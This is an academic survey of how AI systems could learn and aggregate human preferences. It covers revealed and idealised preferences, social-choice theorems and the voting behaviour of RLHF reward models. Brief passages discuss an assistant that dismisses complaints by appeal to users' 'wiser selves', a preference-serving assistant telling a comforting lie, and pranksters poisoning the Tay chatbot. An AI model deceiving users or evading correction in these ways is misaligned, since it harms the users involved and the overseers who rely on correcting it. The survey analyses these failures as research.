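The main objection to following people's choices is that they reflect other influences as well as values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A company can exploit this ambiguity by manipulating people into buying something, then citing the sales as proof that they wanted it.

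Russell treats choices only as evidence, which leaves open how to define the preferences behind them.

### Correcting choices for error

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to correct choices. They describe each choice by the available options and its "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect what someone picks but should not affect which option is better for them. They count one option as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

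Suppose a canteen customer takes whichever of fruit or cake comes first on the counter, but always takes either over a stale roll. By this rule, fruit and cake are both better than the roll, but neither is better than the other. The rule can therefore produce gaps like those in incomplete preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Ben, who picked up anchovies thinking they were tuna, is a clear case. If he takes tuna whenever he reads the labels correctly, the analyst can discard his other choices and rank tuna above anchovies. This approach is attractive because it relies on the person's own choices and leaves the question open when they do not settle it.

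In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the picture of a person that often lies behind such corrections. In this picture, a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and economists can find out what the agent wants by stripping away the distortions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They imagine a customer with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, who could still feel more like cake after seeing the cake first without having made any mistake to correct.

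The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which does not rank the cake and the fruit, than against anyone who discards the cake choices because the customer "really" wants fruit. It also applies to the model of the video app. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which makes system 2 the rational agent inside the shell. But someone who enjoys a late night and regrets it at breakfast has judged the same evening twice. The later judgement may be better because the person is rested and can see the whole evening, or worse because they have forgotten how much fun it was.

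Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that we cannot tell from a theory of preferences which conditions distort a choice, so somebody has to bring in a view about what is good for people. They add that such corrections can only exclude bad evidence, and do not explain what matters about the remaining choices. Corrections seem safest when the person would accept them on learning a plain fact, as Ben would when he opened the can. Correcting someone who knows all the facts and still chooses differently at night is much harder to justify.

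### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers define a person's good by the preferences they would have under better conditions. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids instead, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. The account uses what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself. Similarly, an informed version of a lost tourist would not need a map, but would want the tourist to have one.

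Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of his examples, Fred must choose between two boxes. He wants the diamond in one of them and asks for box A. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B serves Fred better by giving him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The machine would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. It would be more cautious where it could not predict those wishes well, where they contradicted each other, or where people today would find them hard to understand.

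This approach explains how people can be wrong about their own good without appealing to anyone else's list of good things. Lonnie is wrong about milk by his own standards, because he wants to feel better.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could be informed enough to rank all the lives open to them. Their informed self would need to know what living each life is like. But part of what it is like to live in an Amish community is not having lived in many other ways, so someone who already knew many other lives could not experience that one as its members do. The informed self could forget each life before trying the next, but it would have to remember them all to compare them.

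In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the authority of a person's fully informed self. Taking in so much information would change someone's character as well as their beliefs. A shy person might love quiet evenings, for example, while a version of them who had also lived as a soldier, a monk and a pop star might find those evenings dull. It isn't clear why the shy person should care what that version thinks.

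Both objections are weaker if the machine adds only a little information. Lonnie needs to learn one fact, and he would be glad to know it. But Edelman and colleagues point out that the theory does not specify how much information is enough, so the machine must decide where to stop. The order in which someone learns things might matter too. A person who visits a slaughterhouse and then takes a cookery course could end up with different views about meat from someone who did them in the reverse order.

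A machine that serves idealised preferences is also hard to correct. If an assistant tries to give people what they choose and gets it wrong, they can complain, and the complaint is evidence of the mistake. An assistant that aims at what they would want if they were wiser can attribute the complaint to their lack of wisdom, and nobody can check what their wiser self would want. This makes overconfidence in such an assistant even more dangerous.

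### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should follow the standards that suit their social roles instead of anyone's preferences. They give the name "preferentism" to four theses that they want to replace:

1. People's behaviour is roughly what it would be if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
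2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, a system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. To be aligned with several people, a system should satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

They describe these theses as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment accept at least two of them. Against the third thesis, they argue that preferences change and depend on context, so a general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of preferences to match and should instead aim to be a good assistant. A system with a narrow job should meet the criteria for that job, as a translation program should be accurate and readable. The people affected would have to agree on the standards for each role.

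We already judge people by the standards of their role. A good accountant refuses to hide a client's income, however much the client wants it hidden. Role standards can also help when a person's preferences conflict, as when someone keeps watching videos at eleven at night and regrets it at breakfast. A good assistant can remind them of their plan without deciding which preference is the real one.

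But a good assistant is largely one that helps people do what they want, so it still faces the difficulties of finding out what that is. Some roles also have bad standards. In a corrupt office, being a good assistant may mean keeping quiet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that standards need the agreement of everyone they affect, and that the people the office cheats would not agree. That answer relies far more on the process of agreement than on the idea of a role. They present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for it.

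Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that it already includes norms and reasons. In his approach, preferences are over complete futures, which include whether the assistant lied, whether the accountant cheated and why each did so. If people care about those things, their preferences reflect it. Edelman and colleagues accept part of this reply, granting that preference models can technically represent concern for others, social roles and norms.

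A familiar objection to ranking preferences is that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. A model could encode the reasons, but only by distinguishing an impractically large number of situations. A ranking also misses the meaning of customs such as applause. It can place clapping above silence at the end of a concert, but it doesn't record that clapping is how an audience shows appreciation.

Russell's defenders seem to be right about what preferences can contain, but the two views can still disagree about what an assistant should do. Suppose a user asks whether their novel is any good. An honest answer is worth 3 to them and a comforting lie is worth 5, even after counting how much they dislike being lied to. An assistant that serves only this user's preferences will lie, while one that follows the standards of its role will not, if those standards include honesty. Most people probably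 hate being deceived too much for these numbers to be realistic, but some would rather have the comfort. In their case, Russell's defenders have to accept the lie or find someone else whose preferences count against it.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to replace bare preferences with what they call thick models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They also offer these models as an alternative to written principles. If a developer tells a chatbot to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the chatbot could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions. The instruction is too vague to determine which of these is helpful.

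They also argue that anyone who studies preferences already relies on a theory of values. There are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask someone to make. To find out whether a person values integrity, the researcher has to choose revealing ones, such as telling the truth versus being kind, and choosing them requires knowing what integrity is.

The most developed test comes from three of the same researchers, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman. Their 2024 paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely a means to something else. If you're looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be open and to feel intimate, but only intimacy is a value in this sense.

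The researchers tried their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions. One asked how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they thought was important in answering, and wrote up each value on a card. Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph. Some participants first said the chatbot should tell the girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on things like helping her find trusted mentors with more life experience.

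About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank first. That is high agreement for such a subject, but the figures measure only what people thought of the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so the trial does not show that an assistant built this way would treat anyone better.

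The method may also be less neutral than it looks. Someone who opposes abortion because of scripture may regard that as their deepest reason, while finding a mentor is a way of reaching a decision, not a view about which decision is right. The chatbot interviewer could also have influenced people. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users want from what a model has suggested to them. In their comparison of approaches, they describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical" and list few working examples.

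## How could the preferences of many people be combined in principle?

A machine that knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to decide what to do when people wanted different things. Sometimes it can avoid this decision by treating groups differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts people into groups with similar priorities and learns a separate policy for each group. But a town that builds one bypass cannot give each group its own route, so a machine that plans the bypass has to combine their preferences.

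### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about the form the combination must take, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the axioms of expected utility theory.
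2. Society's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does society.

It follows that a weighted sum of people's utilities represents society's ranking:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where every weight is positive

Suppose Ann and Bob must share one of three options.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's scale tripled |
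|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The formula is a sum because of how the premises treat lotteries. A coin toss between X and Y is worth 0.5 on average to both Ann and Bob. Suppose another option, W, is worth exactly 0.5 to each of them. Both are indifferent between W and the toss, so by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society values the toss halfway between X and Y, so it must give W that same value. The same argument works for other odds and other options, and only weighted sums meet all the resulting constraints.

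The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If society values X and Y equally, the premise requires society to be indifferent between choosing X outright and tossing a coin to decide between X and Y, although the toss seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance. A defender can reply that having a fair chance is part of what happens to Bob, so a full description of the outcomes should include it.

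The theorem does not determine the weights. In the table, Z has the highest unweighted sum. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so Bob's utilities could just as well be 0, 3 and 1.8, and Y would then have the highest sum. Z wins only if a point on Bob's original scale is given between 2/3 and 3/2 times the weight of a point on Ann's.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) points out that a plain sum of people's rewards can encode any weighted sum, because a designer can multiply each person's rewards by that person's weight beforehand. Even when a system adds up everyone's rewards "equally", the choice of scale for each person's rewards therefore sets the weights.

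The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem is about people's well-being at all. Ann's 0.6 for Z comes from the gambles she would accept. Z might also give her 60% of the benefit of X, but it might give her only 36% if she dislikes risk and her utility is the square root of her benefit. If Bob is the same, Z provides 0.72 units of benefit in total and X provides 1, but the sum of utilities still favours Z. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning until decision theory gave it one, so there was no separate quantity for him to miss. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start from someone who already adds up well-being when no risk is involved. They show that if this person's ranking can be extended to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's conditions, anyone else who obeys the conditions must also add up well-being, though possibly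 with different weights.

Greaves accepts that the weights are a separate problem and that Harsanyi did not solve it.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

A simple way to compare people is to score each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. The table already uses this scale, and Z has the highest total. But suppose we add a fourth option, V, which Ann likes exactly as much as Y and which Bob finds as far below X as X is below Y. Bob's scores are now 0 for V, 0.5 for X, 0.8 for Z and 1 for Y. The totals become 1.5 for X and 1.4 for Z, so adding an option that nobody would choose changes the winner from Z to X. The method also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, as if a choice of lunch mattered as much to a mildly hungry person as to someone with a severe allergy.

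The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit for comparing preferences. If Ann can distinguish 10 steps between her worst and best options and Bob can distinguish 30, Bob's scale counts three times as much and Y wins. This gives the weights an empirical basis, but a wine taster who notices finer differences than other people does not necessarily care more about the wine.

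Harsanyi proposed imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Heath (1988) quotes his distinction between personal preferences, which may favour oneself and one's friends, and moral preferences, which come from seriously trying to give everyone's interests the same weight. The observer's position is meant to produce moral preferences. Greaves explains that, on standard decision theory, the observer would rank societies by the sum of people's utilities, while the philosopher John Rawls thought people in a similar position would choose the society whose worst-off members did best. Either way, the observer has to know whether being Ann with X is better than being Bob with Y, which is the comparison the thought experiment was supposed to provide. Harsanyi believed that people can judge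 this by imagining themselves with someone else's tastes, because human psychology is similar enough across people.

Sceptics doubt that there is any fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. Tripling the scale used for Bob's utility changes none of his choices, so his choices cannot show which scale is right. Harsanyi acknowledged in a 1955 paper that the older view of welfare, as a sum of utilities that anyone could measure and compare by intuition, had not survived this kind of criticism. He also described the alternative recommended by the economist Abram Bergson, which was to let each evaluator choose a formula for social welfare based on their own ethical judgements. On this view, a machine could not discover how much weight to give each person, because that is a moral decision.

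This is awkward for Russell's third principle, which makes behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. Mononen partly addresses the problem in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* by proving that when preferences depart from expected utility theory, one can often separate the weights from the utilities. A machine could then infer the weights from an existing social ranking, but this would not show that the ranking was fair.

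Scepticism about comparisons between people is hard to maintain in ordinary life, though. Nearly everyone would agree that one person's broken leg is worse than another's stubbed toe, and doctors are expected to make such comparisons when deciding whom to treat first. These judgements rely on assumptions about how similar people are, much as judgements about whether someone has made a mistake rely on assumptions about what people want. Sen showed that even rough comparisons can settle many choices. In Ann and Bob's case, it is enough to know that Bob's stake is between two thirds and one and a half times Ann's.

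Some rules need fewer comparisons. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers three: adding people's values, maximising the value to the worst-off person, and multiplying the values, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. Multiplication gives 0 for X and Y and 0.36 for Z. Tripling Bob's scale triples every product, so Z still wins. However, the product depends on where each person's scale starts, which in bargaining is usually what they would get if no one agreed. If that were 0 for Ann but −1 for Bob, X would score 1 × 1 = 1 and Z would score 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. X would win because Bob has more to lose if no one agrees. Nash's rule avoids comparing the size of people's stakes, but it requires deciding where their scales start, and it may favour people who have less to lose without an agreement.

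### Arrow's theorem

If comparisons are so troublesome, a machine could ignore utilities and work from rankings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a high price. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking. Arrow asked for three further properties:

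- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- **Independence.** Society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** No one person's strict preferences always become society's.

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y; the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two; and no one person's preferences always determine the group's. Majority voting meets these conditions but can fail to produce a transitive ranking. If one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities of two to one prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Reinforcement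 learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not avoid this problem, because fitting a single reward model to many raters' comparisons also amounts to a kind of voting.

Comparable utilities can avoid this problem because they give the rule information that rankings leave out. Ann ranks the options X, Z, Y and Bob ranks them Y, Z, X. If Z were worth 0.4 to each of them instead of 0.6, their rankings would stay the same, but Z's total would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, below the totals for X and Y. A rule that adds utilities can distinguish these cases. It also satisfies a weaker form of independence, since its ranking of X and Z depends only on people's utilities for X and Z.

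Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the rule can use each person's utilities but can't compare them between people. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 is an attempt to make them comparable without justifying the comparison, and it breaks independence, as when option V reversed the order of X and Z. Escaping Arrow's theorem by adding utilities therefore requires defending some way of comparing them between people.

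### Malice and envy

Adding up people's preferences counts all of them, including some that seem to deserve no weight. Suppose ten people would each gain 1 unit of utility from seeing a man humiliated, and he would lose 5. The total is +5, so a machine that maximizes the sum would humiliate him.

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it cannot oblige anyone to help satisfy another person's ill will. He therefore excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he also sets aside mistaken preferences, such as a pneumonia patient's wish for a drug that will not work, and spurious ones, such as a neurotic compulsion to keep washing one's hands. Malice need not be mistaken or spurious, because a malicious person can know all the facts and sincerely want someone else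 to suffer.

Excluding malicious preferences therefore requires a moral judgement that does not come from the preferences themselves, and critics say this gives up the idea of simply serving what people want. The exclusion also conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose two enemies could both lose £10, and each would enjoy the other's loss more than they minded their own. Both would prefer this to keeping their money, but a society that ignored malice would not. Harsanyi's theorem can still be applied to people's preferences once the malice is removed, but unanimity among actual people then no longer settles what society should prefer.

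Malicious preferences are also hard to identify. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes antisocial preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even if it makes oneself worse off too. It distinguishes them from altruistic punishment, in which someone accepts a loss to punish a person who has broken a social norm. In both cases, an observer sees one person accept a loss to harm another. A machine that learns from behaviour would have to infer the motive to determine whether to count the preference.

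Envy is more common than sadism and can do similar things to a sum. Suppose Ann cares only about her own income, *a*, while Bob cares about his income, *b*, and also about being ahead of Ann, with a strength of *k*. The sum of their utilities is

a + b + k(b − a) = (1 − k)a + (1 + k)b

If *k* is 0.5, a pound for Bob counts three times as much as a pound for Ann, only because he envies her. If *k* is above 1, the machine should burn Ann's money even if Bob gets none of it. Russell observes in *Human Compatible* that pride and envy enter this kind of formula in the same way as malice. Yet ignoring every comparison people make would also mean disregarding a worker who resents earning less than a colleague for the same job, a complaint that may be about fairness.

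The result changes when two people both want to be ahead. Suppose two neighbours can each buy a flashier car whose only benefit is putting its owner ahead of the other. Buying the car lowers the buyer's utility by 3. Being the only one with such a car adds 5, and being the only one without it subtracts 5. If neither buys, both get 0. If one buys, the buyer gets 2 and the other gets −5. If both buy, neither is ahead and each gets −3.

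An assistant that serves only one neighbour will recommend the car whatever the other does, since buying yields 2 rather than 0 if the other doesn't buy, and −3 rather than −5 if the other does. Two such assistants will leave both neighbours at −3. A machine that serves both will recommend that neither buys, because one neighbour's lead is always the other's deficit, so only the cost of the cars affects the total. It can recommend this without disapproving of the rivalry, but it needs enough authority over both neighbours to keep either from buying a car alone, and people may not want to give a machine that authority.

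### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study the case where people assign different probabilities. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person, judged by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for someone else, judged by theirs.

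In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

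No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27. With roughly equal weights it splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it always favours the same person. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine has since observed. It must also judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5, and she gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while he gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving her the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. When people share the same beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

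Small differences in foresight can have a large effect over time. If Alice assigns a 60% probability to what actually happens on each of 20 days and Bob assigns 50%, her weight grows to about 38 times his.

This is arguably fair because both people chose the policy and each expected to gain from it. Critch and Russell are thinking of companies or states negotiating over a shared machine, and they hope more attractive terms will make rival states less likely to race to build their own. In that setting, it seems reasonable to hold people to a bet they understood.

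But Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the cake. Whatever the true chance that it is red, the bet gives them a combined average of 30, while splitting the cake gives them 40. If the two colours are equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. This is a good reason for a machine to tell Alice and Bob what it knows about cakes before it accepts their bet. Critch and Russell assume that this stage is over, since in their model each person already knows what the other believes and has no wish to change their mind. They suggest that future work should help people share information first, perhaps in return for a change in the weights.

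The case for shifting weights is weaker still for a machine that serves the public. Someone with little schooling may predict badly without ever having agreed to bet on their predictions, and their pain still matters just as much. The losers may also refuse to honour the arrangement once they see the outcome, and Critch and Russell note that its benefits depend on everyone keeping to it.

Differences in patience can also affect how much each person's preferences count. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* adds up people's rewards after discounting each person's at their own rate. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.001 if it goes to the impatient person and 0.35 if it goes to the patient one. A machine that maximizes this sum will plan the distant future almost entirely around the patient person.

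### Assistance games with several people

If the machine has to learn people's preferences instead of already knowing them, people may have a reason to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. In the original assistance game, one person and the robot share a goal, so the person gains nothing by deceiving it. In the version with several people, the robot serves the group while each person wants the best result for themselves.

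Suppose two flatmates each set the thermostat for a day, and a robot then sets it permanently to the average. One likes 20 degrees and the other likes 24, so honest demonstrations lead to 22. If the second flatmate sets it to 28 instead, the average is 24, as they wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations is vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration, and that a computer can quickly find a person's best misleading demonstration.

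A cleverer method of combining the demonstrations would not fix the problem in general, because of a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. Fickinger and colleagues call a method straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. When demonstrations have no consequences of their own, the theorem implies that any straightforward method must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds of method. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person alone choose from a fixed menu.

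Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by making demonstrations matter to the people who give them. The second flatmate has to spend a day at 28 degrees to mislead the robot. Let β be the importance of the demonstration's own results relative to those of the robot's later action. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures rationality.) If rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, they prove that every method is straightforward once β is greater than M. In a one-step choice, this is because a person who demonstrates dishonestly loses at least one point, which they multiply by β, and can gain at most M from the robot.

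β also helps at smaller values. When three people vote on three options, with the most popular option winning and ties broken at random, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to vote strategically falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for writing such things.

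Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not tell the robot everything it needs. In an earlier workshop paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) prove that a robot that learns only each person's favourite option can keep choosing badly for as long as it operates. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total although it is nobody's favourite. Their solution is to let people take turns choosing and to carry out a person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they go on to reveal their second and third choices. With M options, the best possible total is then at most about √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes that every person's utilities add up to the same amount, which fixes by assumption how one person's utilities compare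 with another's.

The guarantee of honesty also works best when people least need the robot, because it requires a large β, which means that people get most of their reward from what they do themselves. In one simulation in which two people guided a robot around a grid, the dishonest person had a reason to mislead it unless β was above about 100. If people spend an afternoon demonstrating their preferences to a machine whose decisions would affect them for decades, β is close to zero, and they lose almost nothing by exaggerating.

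## What do current training methods do when people disagree?

When developers fit one RLHF reward model to comparisons from many raters, they are in effect holding a vote.

### One reward model as a vote

Suppose five raters compare three answers to the same question. Three raters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

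| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average win share. This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its place on every ballot. The reward model can therefore prefer answer B even when answer A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two.

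This happens because the fitting chooses scores that make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In this example, the scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins. The model predicts that raters will choose B over A about 58% of the time, although 60% of them chose A. No three scores can match all the results in the table, and these come closest overall.

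The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it wins only because raters also saw C. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, yet adding C to the comparisons changes the winner, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Developers can therefore affect the outcome by choosing which answers to show raters.

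Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students benefit a lot from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while richer students find it slightly annoying. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. The answer is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons with an answer that leaves the grant out, so training discourages it.

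If the low-income students gained only 3, the average would be −0.2, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. Pooling does work when raters' differences from the average are random and equally spread for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because students differ about the grant far more than about most advice. Giving extreme preferences their full weight would have helped here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous elsewhere because it would also favour people with extreme views.

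### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda count never ranks B above A when every rater prefers A, but a real reward model might. It has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it works from their features, which limits the rankings it can produce. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the usual fitting method, along with a broad family of similar ones, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. These methods can also contradict the majority on some pairs of answers when a different weighted sum would agree with it on every pair.

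Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with a single rater. Suppose the rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and courtesy a weight of 1, and compares three answers. The long answer scores 1 on detail and 0 on courtesy, the short answer scores 0 on both, and the courteous answer scores −0.01 on detail and 0.01 on courtesy. The rater therefore slightly prefers the courteous answer to the short one.

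Now suppose the combined size of the model's weights is limited, so that putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Two of the three comparisons involve the long answer and depend almost entirely on detail. The best fit therefore puts a weight of about 1 on detail and 0.004 on courtesy, which places the courteous answer below the short one. When raters disagree, the fitting itself keeps the weights small, even without an imposed limit, because large weights would make the model confidently wrong about many of the raters.

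Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of fixed width. They also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, but majorities can still lose there.

These worst-case proofs rely on carefully placed answers, but there is some evidence that ordinary data causes trouble too. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) designed a fitting method that penalises each unanimous or majority preference the reward gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, it made 16% fewer of these errors than the standard method. So the standard method did make such errors on real data, and the new one still made most of them.

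### How much benefit can training lose?

A developer might accept some overruled majorities if users were well served on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far short of that a training method can fall. They define its distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

for the worst possible population of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users could have had five times as much. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and everyone chooses according to the Boltzmann model with the same β. That shared β supplies a common unit for comparing people, much as Edgeworth's smallest noticeable difference did, and it is open to the same doubts.

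The loss arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If β is 10, someone who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0 picks A nearly 100% of the time, 50 percentage points above chance. Someone who values B at 0.01 and A at 0 picks B 52.5% of the time, 2.5 points above chance. The first person cares 100 times as much but shifts the results only 20 times as far.

Suppose 4.8% of users are like the first person and value every answer except A at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so in a comparison between any two answers, each is chosen 50% of the time. A is worth about 0.048 on average and each other answer about 0.0095, a fifth as much, but the data doesn't distinguish A from the others. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly choose one of the others.

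Gölz and colleagues turn this example into a general limit. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 5 when β is 10. Here too, noisier choices reveal more about how strongly people feel.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, instead of giving each answer a score. In the example with five raters, it always gives A. If equal majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it gives each answer a third of the time. The table compares Nash learning with RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for large β. DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

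| Method | No limit on changes to the starting model | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all |

The right-hand column is closer to practice, because RLHF usually penalises moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 10 again. Almost everyone values answer X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The starting model almost never gives Z, so training can only choose between X and Y. If raters nearly always compare X and Y with Z and hardly ever with each other, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, because the few people who prefer Y choose it every time, while X almost always loses. RLHF therefore favours Y, which is worth 0.0002 on average, over X, which is worth about 0.1.

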